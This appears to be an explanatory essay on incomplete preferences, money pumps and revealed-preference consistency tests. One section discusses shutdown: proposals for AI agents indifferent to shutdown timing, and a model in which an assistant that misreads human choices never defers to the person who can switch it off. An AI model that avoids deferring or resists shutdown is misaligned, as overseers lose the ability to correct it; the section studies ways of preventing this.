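Completeness is a condition on Noor's preferences. She can lack a preference between the careers even if, as a sceptic might say, one is in fact better for her and she hasn't worked out which.

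Another answer is that Noor has a single scale of value but can't detect small differences on it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a chooser with one utility function who can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than some threshold. Such a chooser might still not prefer the orchestra after one raise, but would have to prefer it after two if each raise was large enough to notice. The original orchestra post is at most one threshold below medicine, and two noticeable raises lift it by more than two thresholds, so it ends up more than one threshold above medicine. If Noor notices both raises and is still undecided, a fixed threshold can't explain the indecision.

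### A set of utility functions

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out how much of expected utility theory holds without completeness. Under the remaining axioms, there is a utility function such that whenever a person prefers lottery A to lottery B, A has the higher expected utility, and whenever she is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. The converse does not hold. A function that fits Noor's preferences might assign 7 to the orchestra and 6 to medicine even though she does not prefer the orchestra. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, studied such one-way representations for preferences that contain no cycles but need not be transitive.

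*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. It proves that, when the space of prizes is compact (as any finite list of prizes is), a preference relation over lotteries satisfies transitivity, independence and a form of continuity if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. A person strictly prefers A if at least one function ranks A higher and none ranks B higher. She has a gap if some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher.

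Suppose two functions represent Noor's preferences. One measures how much music there is in her life and the other how much good she does for other people.

| Outcome | Music | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 10 | 4 |
| Medicine | 4 | 10 |
| Present job | 0 | 0 |

Before Noor had any offers, she was considering three jobs but had time to apply for only one. If that application failed, she would stay in her present job.

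| Application | Expected music | Expected service |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of an orchestra post | 5 | 2 |
| 60% chance of an orchestra post | 6 | 2.4 |
| 30% chance of a medical place | 1.2 | 3 |

Both functions rank a 60% chance of an orchestra post above a 50% chance, so Noor strictly prefers it. But the music function ranks both chances above the medical application and the service function ranks both below it, so she has a gap in both comparisons. The small improvement from 50% to 60% doesn't close the gap, but a larger one to 75% does, because a 75% chance scores 7.5 for music and 3 for service, which is at least as good as the medical application on both counts. She prefers the medical application if her chance with the orchestra is 12% or lower, prefers the orchestra application if it is 75% or higher, and has a gap in between.

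The proof of the theorem is geometric when there are finitely many outcomes. Replacing one lottery with another shifts probability between outcomes. Independence implies that a shift acceptable from one starting point is acceptable from any other, as are larger and smaller versions of it. Transitivity implies that the sum of two acceptable shifts is also acceptable. The acceptable shifts therefore form a cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. A flat surface through the origin separates this cone from any given shift outside it. The equation of the surface assigns a number to each outcome, and these numbers are a utility function. No shift in the cone lowers expected utility under this function, but the shift outside it does. A shift is therefore acceptable exactly when it does not lower expected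 utility under any of the functions obtained this way.

Continuity has to be defined more carefully here than for complete preferences. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of that paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger condition replaces the original continuity condition.

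The set U is unique only in a limited sense. Adding an average of its members doesn't change the preferences it represents, because if both of Noor's functions assign a higher value to one option than to another, their average does too. A third value that always matched that average wouldn't change Noor's preferences, so we can't tell from her preferences how many values she has.

### Desirable gambles and completed preferences

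Noor's gap comes from a conflict between values, but gaps can also come from uncertainty. The statistician Peter Walley based his theory of such cases on the *desirable gamble*, one that a person would accept rather than do nothing. A set of desirable gambles is coherent if it meets four conditions. It includes every gamble that might win something and cannot lose. It excludes the gamble that always pays nothing. If it includes a gamble, it also includes that gamble at any higher or lower stakes. If it includes two gambles, it also includes their sum.

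Suppose Omar knows little about a bent coin. He will accept a gamble that wins £3 on heads and loses £2 on tails, and also one that loses £2 on heads and wins £3 on tails. Together they win £1 either way, so they don't conflict. Adding and rescaling these two gambles commits him to accepting every gamble, apart from the one that pays nothing, whose expected gain is zero or more for every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. He is not committed to accepting an even bet of £1 on heads or on tails, so he can leave betting and not betting unranked. If he had instead accepted a gamble that wins £1 on heads and loses £2 on tails, and another that loses £2 on heads and wins £1 on tails, together they would lose £1 whatever happened, and his set of accepted gambles would be incoherent.

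Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability would require Omar to name one fair price for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Walley's theory lets him set a highest buying price of 40p and a lowest selling price of 60p. In 2017, Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda proved that Walley's theory is equivalent to a theory of incomplete preferences based on independence, so conflicts of value like Noor's and doubts like Omar's can have the same mathematical form.

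Beliefs and values are harder to separate when both are incomplete. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities in which an outcome's value may depend on the state of the world. Only one member of the set has to split into an ordinary probability function and an ordinary utility function. Duarte finds a related problem in which a person's overall preferences may rank outcomes the same way in every state even though the individual utility functions representing them do not, so a test that the whole set passes may fail for its members.

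Another approach is to check whether a person *could* fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, give a condition modelled on de Finetti's. They treat a preference for gamble *f* over gamble *g* as a commitment to give up *g* in exchange for *f*. A person is incoherent if some finite list of these exchanges, at stakes chosen by an opponent, leaves her no better off in any state and either includes an exchange based on a strict preference or produces a definite loss overall. The theory has several versions, which differ in what counts as a definite loss.

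In August 2025 they proved that any preferences that meet this condition can be extended to complete preferences that also meet it. The initial preferences need not be transitive. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C without having compared A and C. The condition forbids her to prefer C to A, because the three exchanges would cancel out. A completed version of her preferences will rank A above C.

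Real numbers cannot always represent the completed preferences. Omar could fill his gaps by settling on any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. If he wants to settle as close to 0.4 as possible while still strictly preferring his first gamble to nothing, no real number works. At exactly 0.4 the gamble's expected value is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, so he is indifferent, and for any real number above 0.4, another is closer to 0.4. Pedersen and Alexander allow utilities and probabilities from larger number systems, which include *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. If ε is an infinitesimal and the chance of heads is 0.4 + ε, the gamble is worth 5ε, which is just above zero.

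Mathematicians call number systems of this kind non-Archimedean. They can also represent preferences that violate continuity, such as those of the person who won't risk death for a second sweet. One sweet might be worth 1, two sweets 2 and sudden death −1/ε, which is lower than any ordinary negative number. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved a theorem for preferences that satisfy a form of continuity in one region and treat options outside it as incommensurable with those inside. The proof uses Aumann's result where completeness fails.

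The extension theorem gives the view a standard that real people might meet: preferences are coherent if there is some consistent way to complete them. It doesn't determine which completion is correct. Pedersen and Alexander state the theorem for gambles whose payoffs are already in units of utility, so someone must already have decided how much each outcome is worth, which is the part that Noor finds difficult. They say that routine arguments carry the theorem over to von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries.

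### A money pump for gaps

The main objection is that an agent with gaps can lose money. Let A be Noor's orchestra contract, A− the same contract at £500 a year less, and B the medical place. She prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with A. A recruiter offers to exchange it for B, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A to B. The recruiter then offers to exchange B for A−, and she may accept again. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with a contract she likes less than the one she started with, even though she knew about both offers in advance. Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

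Noor can refuse either exchange without acting against any preference, so this pump never forces a loss, unlike the dean's scheme against the academic with cyclic preferences. Her preferences do permit a loss, and Gustafsson relies on his principle of precaution to argue that this is enough to make them irrational.

Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that Noor can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she refuses A− because she prefers A. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and never makes her act against a preference, under three conditions. Her strict preferences must be transitive, she must know in advance which exchanges she will face, and she must be able to predict her later choices and take them into account.

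To see why the policy never conflicts with her preferences, suppose Noor can keep X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If she liked both Y and Z less than X, she would foresee this and keep X, so if she moves on, at least one of them is not worse than X. Suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy requires her to take Z. That would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and she would have kept X.

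Thornley drew the wider conclusion that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse, by their own preferences, than others available to them. The representation theorems aren't about losses, and arguments about sure losses from bets apply to degrees of belief rather than preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

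Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so if the pump against preferential gaps fails, they apply only to agents without gaps. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. She might choose C over A, pay a penny to exchange C for B, and pay another to exchange B for A. Thornley answers that an agent with foresight would see at the start that choosing C leads to A minus two pence, and would choose A instead.

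### Whether the gaps survive

One criticism of Thornley's policy is that it makes choice depend on history. Suppose Noor and a colleague have the same preferences, and both now hold a medical place that they can exchange for A−. The policy requires Noor to refuse because she turned down A, but it allows her colleague, who never had A, to accept. This violates Gustafsson's separability principle, under which a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

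People who accept that principle have a reason to reject the policy, but the policy is much less demanding than the resolute choice that would protect Sam's preferences in the pump for independence. Sam must turn down $1 million at a moment when he prefers to take it, whereas Noor only uses her past to choose between options that her preferences leave open.

Another criticism is that an agent who follows such a policy gradually turns into an agent with complete preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, examines this possibility using a more exact version of the policy, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and picks one that no other such plan strictly beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from later choices never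 accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is weaker than transitivity and is also the exact condition under which preferences have a complete and transitive extension.

Petersen argues that the rule doesn't fill the gaps in the agent's preferences as long as the agent knows what choices it may face. For example, a mule may be unable to compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, even though it could just as well have started towards the water.

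Unexpected offers, however, can restrict Noor's choices. If she has swapped A for B and the recruiter then surprises her with A−, she must refuse it to avoid a loss, even though she has a gap between B and A−. Petersen proves that this restriction has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes. However many surprises the agent meets, it can still choose freely among at least one option from each class.

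That assumption rules out many ordinary gaps, including Noor's. She can compare a 50% chance of the orchestra with an 80% chance, and an 80% chance of the orchestra with a 30% chance of medicine, but not a 50% chance of the orchestra with a 30% chance of medicine. Her options can't be sorted into such classes, so this limit doesn't apply to her. A weaker result still applies. If she can't compare certain options with each other and prefers nothing else to any of them, her choice between them stays open.

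In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. They model such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for a new one only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
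| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could agree to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities. Suppose this moves them from mushroom to anchovy 10% of the time, and from anchovy to pepperoni 10% of the time. They then get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni 10 percentage points more often and mushroom 10 points less often, and each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that ranks two options but can't compare either of them with a third would do better by committing itself to more complete preferences. Noor's preferences in the small-improvement argument have this structure.

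They present the argument as informal and list its weaknesses. John and David must agree about which offers are likely. They plan ahead when they make the agreement, but afterwards consider only the pizza in front of them. The argument also depends on how the agent treats a gap in its preferences. John and David refuse to trade in either direction, so they miss exchanges that would help them later. Petersen's agent may trade in either direction, and has already rejected any plan that it likes less than another.

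Wentworth objected that the rule merely fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, because the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. Petersen replied that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again, which an agent with a strict preference would not do.

If no plan or random mixture of plans scores higher on both of Noor's utility functions, her plan is the best for some fixed weighting of music against service. An observer can therefore describe what she does as maximising a single utility function. But that function would describe one arbitrary choice, and her next choice might need a different weighting. Wentworth's description is adequate for predicting how she will carry out her plan, but a definition of her values should not include a weighting that she picked only because she had to do something.

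### Incomplete preferences in AI systems

Thornley has also proposed designing AI agents with gaps between outcomes that differ in when the agent is shut down, so that the agents have no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that safe AI systems need to handle incomplete preferences because people have them.

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting people say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone with two utility functions makes a forced choice by taking a weighted average of them, with weights that vary a little between occasions. Suppose Noor's weight on music varies around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the average weight, the 60% chance of an orchestra post scores 0.48 more than the 30% chance of a medical place, and 0.52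 more than the 50% chance of an orchestra post. These differences are almost the same size, but by their formula she picks the 60% chance over the medical place only about 81% of the time. She picks it over the 50% chance every time, because both of her utility functions favour it. A system that models her choices with one utility function will treat her reversals as mistakes.

This misreading matters in their model of an AI assistant, which can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. If the assistant believes that the person makes mistakes and relies on a single best guess about her utility function, it never defers. This held in 1,000 simulations, in each of which the assistant learned from 30 error-prone choices. If the person makes no mistakes and can report that she finds two options incomparable, no alternative is better than deferring according to every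 one of her utility functions.

This is a good reason to let people say that they can't compare two answers. It doesn't prove that every safe system must represent gaps in preferences, because in the same model an assistant that tracks its uncertainty may defer even to someone who seems to make mistakes.

The argument for non-Archimedean utility concerns shutdown. Suppose a system gets 100 units of utility for obeying a shutdown instruction and up to 10 for each task it completes. Eleven tasks could then outweigh the instruction. Making obedience infinitely valuable doesn't help if infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, because the system could no longer tell which of two obedient plans is better. Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* utility, which compares two options on obedience first and on the tasks only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and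 then their second. Infinitesimals can give the same ordering. If obeying is worth 1 and each unit of task value is worth an infinitesimal ε, no finite number of tasks adds up to 1.

Strict priorities of this kind suit an instruction as clear as "shut down". They work badly for a rule such as "do not kill", because driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a system that put the rule first could never drive to fetch a coffee. The paper suggests that surrounding safeguards could help in such cases, and it leaves open how to build a lexicographic utility into a real system.

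### Where the utility functions come from

The multi-utility theorem guarantees that a suitable set of functions exists, but it doesn't identify what the functions correspond to in a person's life. In Noor's case, the labels "music" and "service" were given as part of the example. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, objects that theorists usually treat the set as a black box. The paper shows how to construct it from the preferences themselves, as the set of all utility functions that respect them. When there are finitely many options, a computer can describe this set with a finite list of inequalities.

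This makes the set less mysterious, but it doesn't identify anyone's values. Suppose we know only that Noor prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. Aryal's set then contains every function that assigns A at least as high a value as A−, whatever value it assigns B. Some of these functions rank medicine far above both contracts and others rank it far below, but Noor might not have any value that matches either ranking.

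Learning the functions from behaviour requires further assumptions. Benavoli and colleagues generated 100 choices from two known utility functions, and a learning program recovered both, up to changes that preserve how each function ranks the options, but the program was set to look for two. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) instead gives each option an upper and a lower utility. It shows how aggregate data on choices can place bounds on these utilities and, with a suitable additional variable, rule out the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti applied the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Upper and lower utilities can show that a voter finds two candidates hard to compare, but they don't identify the conflicting reasons.

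A gap may come from a lack of confidence rather than from conflicting values. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) proposes that a person has a gap when she isn't confident enough in her beliefs for the stakes involved. Someone might readily bet £5 on a new medicine's safety but be unable to decide whether to give it to her child. More evidence could close that kind of gap, but learning more about both careers might not close Noor's.

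A set of utility functions also places no limit on how many pairs of outcomes a person may leave unranked. Someone who compares no two outcomes trivially satisfies transitivity and independence, and no money pump can force her into a loss, because she prefers no outcome to any other. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are, separately for her beliefs and her tastes. A definition of value coherence could use such a measure to require that a person's values settle at least some of her choices, but it would still have to specify how many and which ones.

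## Coherence as consistency in recorded choices

A utility function, or a set of them, ranks more pairs of options than anyone could ask a person about. Economists who work with data therefore start with a finite record of what a person chose and what else she could have chosen, and test whether any stable set of preferences could have produced it. On this view, coherence is a property of the record and comes in degrees.

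The method uses *revealed preference*, a preference attributed to a person based on what she chose when she had other options. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 for consumers. Prices and a consumer's budget determine exactly what else she could have bought.

### The Generalized Axiom and Afriat's theorem

Suppose Priya spends £10 a week at a fruit stall.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost at the other week's prices |
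|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50p | £1 | 4 apples, 8 pears | £8 |
| 2 | £1 | 50p | 10 apples | £5 |

In week 1 she could have bought ten apples for £5 and had £5 left over, but she bought the mixed basket. In week 2 she could have bought the mixed basket for £8, but she bought ten apples. If more money always lets her buy something she likes better, she has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

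A person directly reveals a preference for basket X over basket Y if she bought X when Y cost no more. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such preferences leads from X to Y, she never bought Y when X cost less.

In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases is consistent with utility maximisation if and only if it satisfies an equivalent condition. Let *p*ₜ be the prices in week *t*, *x*ₜ the basket bought, and *p*ₜ·*x* the cost of basket *x* at those prices. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions.

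1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers *u*ₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above 0, such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for all weeks *s* and *t*.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that ranks each week's basket at least as high as everything else affordable that week.

In the second condition, *u*ₜ is the utility of week *t*'s basket and λₜ is the utility of an extra pound that week. Priya's record would require *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −5λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −5λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

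When suitable numbers exist, they define a utility function in which the utility of any basket *x* is the lowest value of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ) across all weeks *t*. Each recorded basket *x*ₜ then has utility *u*ₜ, and nothing else the person could have afforded in week *t* has a higher utility.

The function in the third condition ranks every pair of baskets, including pairs the person never faced. A record that satisfies GARP therefore can't show that she has preferential gaps, even if she has many. For example, Noor could not compare an orchestra with medical school, but her purchases at a fruit stall could still satisfy GARP.

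### How large a violation is

A record either satisfies GARP or violates it, so economists have devised measures of how badly a record fails. The most common is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It scales every budget down by the same factor *e*, so a comparison counts only if the rejected basket cost no more than *e* times what the person spent. Priya's week 1 comparison disappears when *e* falls below 0.5, and her week 2 comparison when *e* falls below 0.8. Because the contradiction needs both comparisons, it disappears once *e* falls below 0.8, so her CCEI is 0.8. A record that satisfies GARP has a CCEI of 1.

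Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose measuring violations by how much money a trader could extract from the consumer. The trader buys the mixed basket at week 2's prices for £8 and sells it to Priya at week 1's prices for £10. He also buys ten apples at week 1's prices for £5 and sells them to her at week 2's prices for £10. His £7 profit is 35% of the £20 she spends, and this percentage is her money pump index. For a longer cycle, the index is the sum of *p*ₖ·(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) divided by the sum of *p*ₖ·*x*ₖ, where the first basket follows the last.

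"The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations" uses two years of supermarket records from 494 American households to calculate the money pump index, the amount of money someone could extract from a household by exploiting its inconsistent choices. Of these households, 396 violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), but the index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of that size, though the paper's statistical test tends to be too lenient.

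*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) shows that the amount the fictional trader could extract also measures how far the consumer falls short of maximising her utility. A record of 26 periods has more than 10²⁵ potential cycles, too many to check one by one. In a comment with the same title as the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using the largest and smallest index across cycles, which a computer can find efficiently.

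The two measures can differ sharply because the CCEI depends only on the comparison in a cycle that is closest to a tie. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a cycle of three baskets in which two comparisons are exact ties. Even the slightest reduction in the budgets breaks the ties, so the CCEI is 1 although the record violates GARP. The money pump index for the same record can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

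Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the usual interpretation of the CCEI, which is that Priya wastes 20% of her money. Calling the money wasted implies that she could have achieved the same thing for less, but no utility function fits her choices, so it is unclear what that thing is. If her aim was only to get the same two baskets, she could have bought each in the other week for £13 in total and saved 35%.

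Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful interpretation. If Priya's CCEI is 0.8, then under some well-behaved utility function, she could not have saved noticeably more than 20% in any week without losing utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, she could have saved almost 20% in at least one week without losing utility. Echenique accepts this wording but points out that it doesn't justify saying flatly that she wastes a fifth of her income. Some economists still use looser language. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, describe the shortfall as money left on the table.

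Echenique's other objection, which matters more for a definition of coherence, is that two people can have the same CCEI even when one seems much more consistent than the other. In Echenique's example, Alice and Bob each switch between two sets of preferences, one that spends 90% of the budget on the first of two goods and one that spends 90% on the second. Over ten periods, Alice switches only once, in the last period, while Bob alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8.

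Another index does distinguish them. As *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* recounts, Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to find the largest part of a record that is consistent with maximisation. Making Alice's record consistent requires removing one period, while Bob's requires removing five. This index ignores how costly each inconsistency is, so it would count a contradiction over pennies the same as one over a fortune. Echenique sensibly recommends reporting several measures together, because the size of a person's losses and the stability of her preferences are different things, and a definition of coherence has to specify which one it measures.

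### Testing beliefs and tastes

Bruno de Finetti applied the same approach to beliefs. Suppose Leila says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 60% and the chance of a dry day is 50%. At those odds she would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it is dry. If she buys both, she pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather, so she is sure to lose 10p. De Finetti's theorem is that a set of stated probabilities permits no such sure loss if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them.

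Andrews uses a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, to measure the largest sure loss. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the stake that an opponent places on it, which is negative if the opponent bets against the event. In each possible state, the opponent's profit is the sum of *b*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over events that happen and −*b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over events that don't. The programme finds the stakes that maximise the opponent's lowest profit across all states, with the absolute values of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This maximum is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Against Leila, the best stakes are −0.5 on rain and −0.5 on a dry day, which guarantee a profit of 0.05, or 5p for every pound staked.

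A person could pass both Afriat's test and de Finetti's and still fail to combine her beliefs and tastes as expected utility theory requires. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a test for this failure, using a record of how someone divides a budget between payments that depend on the state of the world. For example, the record might show how Leila divides her budget between tickets that pay £1 if it rains and tickets that pay £1 if it is sunny, on two occasions when the forecast is the same.

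| Occasion | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a sun ticket | Rain tickets bought | Sun tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 20 | 50 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the 12 tokens she had on the first occasion could not have bought the second set of tickets. But suppose she maximises expected utility, and an extra pound is worth no more to her when she is richer than when she is poorer. On the first occasion, rain tickets cost twice as much as sun tickets, and she still bought more of them. This makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as sun. On the second occasion, sun tickets cost twice as much as rain tickets and she bought more sun tickets, so she must also think sun is at least twice as likely as rain.

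The general test detects contradictions of this kind in longer records. At an optimum, the probability of a state multiplied by the utility of an extra pound in that state equals the price of a ticket multiplied by the utility of an extra token. The probabilities and the utility of a token are unknown, but they cancel out in suitable products of these equations, leaving a condition on prices and payments alone. The condition applies to any list of pairs of payments in which the first payment is always larger, and in which each state and each occasion appears equally often in first and second place. When the price of the first payment in each pair is divided by the price of the second, the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. Pairing Leila's 5 with 2, and her 50 with 20, gives (2 ÷ 1) × (2 ÷ 1) = 4.

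Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies this condition if and only if its choices maximize expected utility for some probabilities and some concave utility function for money. A computer can check the condition efficiently. Leila might still have a good reason for her choices if money is worth different amounts to her in different weather. A weaker version of the test allows for this.

### What a pass establishes

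Andrews argues that no other test of a record can show more about whether a person meets a given standard of rationality, because the conditions in these tests are both necessary and sufficient. If a record satisfies GARP, for example, no further test of it could show that the person isn't maximising some utility function. Andrews proposes applying the tests to AI systems, which can answer thousands of such questions without anyone having to supply the right answers.

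Andrews adds that coherence does not restrict which objective someone pursues, so a person with a terrible objective can still get a perfect score. For example, Peter, who likes mouse droppings, could pass every test above.

A pass may also mean little because the test was too easy. Suppose a shopper with no preferences picks a random point on each of Priya's two budget lines. A third of the possible week 1 baskets would also have been affordable in week 2, and a third of the possible week 2 baskets would have been affordable in week 1. The shopper violates GARP only by picking from both of these thirds, which happens one time in nine, and so passes 89% of the time. If each set of prices came up ten times, the chance of passing would fall to about 3%.

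Adding more weeks of data doesn't always make inconsistency easier to detect. If Priya's income doubled while prices barely changed, her old and new budget lines would never cross, and no pair of choices from them could violate GARP. Researchers often simulate random choices to measure a test's power, its ability to detect inconsistency. Echenique shows that this check can be misleading. In one example with three goods, the simulation gives two pairs of budgets the same power because each pair rearranges the same prices. But a person who switches between two particular sets of preferences has a CCEI of about 0.2 on one pair and commits no violation on the other.

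### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested a broad sample of 1,182 adults from the Dutch population. Each person made 25 choices online about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account and that each was equally likely. The rate of exchange between the accounts varied randomly, so the budget lines crossed often.

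The average CCEI was 0.881. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, and young people scored 5.1 points higher than old people. Among 517 households, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. The estimate ranged from 15% to 19% across the main analyses, and adjusting for earlier years' income barely changed it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the score measures a skill people also use outside the experiment.

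Someone can choose consistently without having sensible aims. Choi and colleagues point out that a person who always puts every point into the same account scores 1, because these choices maximise a utility function that values only that account. Yet this often means buying the more expensive of two equally likely payments. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 chose this way almost every time. To detect such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the score. The average fell to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that people should treat two equally likely accounts as interchangeable, which GARP does not require.

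People do worse on tests of expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, asked students and a sample of American adults to divide money between uncertain events, using 20 budgets chosen through simulations to make the test powerful. Most people satisfied GARP, but the vast majority failed the test for subjective expected utility. They usually bought less of a payment when its price rose, as the theory predicts, but not by enough. The researchers also tested a theory in which people consider several probability functions and prepare for the worst. This theory could explain the choices Ellsberg described, but it accounted for only one more person in the study.

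Dembo and colleagues used a harder task, with three payments and widely varying prices. Only 20 of their 154 participants satisfied GARP exactly, and none satisfied expected utility with equal probabilities. With a more tolerant threshold, a score above 0.9 on each theory's version of the CCEI, 29% of participants passed for expected utility and 68% passed for a broad class of theories that allow several probability functions. Participants who didn't know the probabilities were about as consistent with expected utility as others had been when they knew them. These results are more favorable to alternatives to expected utility than those of Echenique, Imai and Saito, so the failure of one such theory in that experiment doesn't rule out the rest.

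### Choices that disagree with prices

All these experiments measure preferences in a single way. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways, asking people to choose between paired bets and to put a price on each bet. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

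The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the effect would disappear under proper conditions. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money and tried to rule out explanations such as careless answers and strategic bargaining. In one pair of bets, the first offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a $1 loss otherwise, and the second offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a $1.50 loss otherwise. The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The reversals persisted, and they were no less common when people were paid according to their answers.

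Suppose Sam prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6 but prefers the safer bet in a direct choice. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for $6, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.50. Sam would have no bet and $2.50 less than he started with.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who name a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the chance of winning it. If so, Sam's choices and his prices might each be consistent. He would then pass a consistency test on either record alone, but the results would not show which record reflects what he wants.

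### Cycles or noise

People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, which makes it hard to tell whether they violate transitivity. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky studied this with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5. Each of the others had a chance of winning that was 1 in 24 higher and a prize that was 25 cents lower, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Tversky selected eight students from a preliminary session and asked each to choose between every pair 20 times. Some usually chose the larger prize when the gambles were adjacent and the chances looked similar, but the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Their most frequent choices therefore formed a cycle.

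Tversky knew that his participants' answers varied and concluded that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion" (quoted in Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober). He counted someone's preferences as intransitive if they chose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, but A over C less than half the time.

This standard can make transitive preferences look intransitive. Suppose Tom's ranking changes from day to day and is equally likely to be A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. He chooses A over B on two-thirds of days, and does the same for B over C and C over A. His most frequent choices form a cycle, although his preferences are transitive every day.
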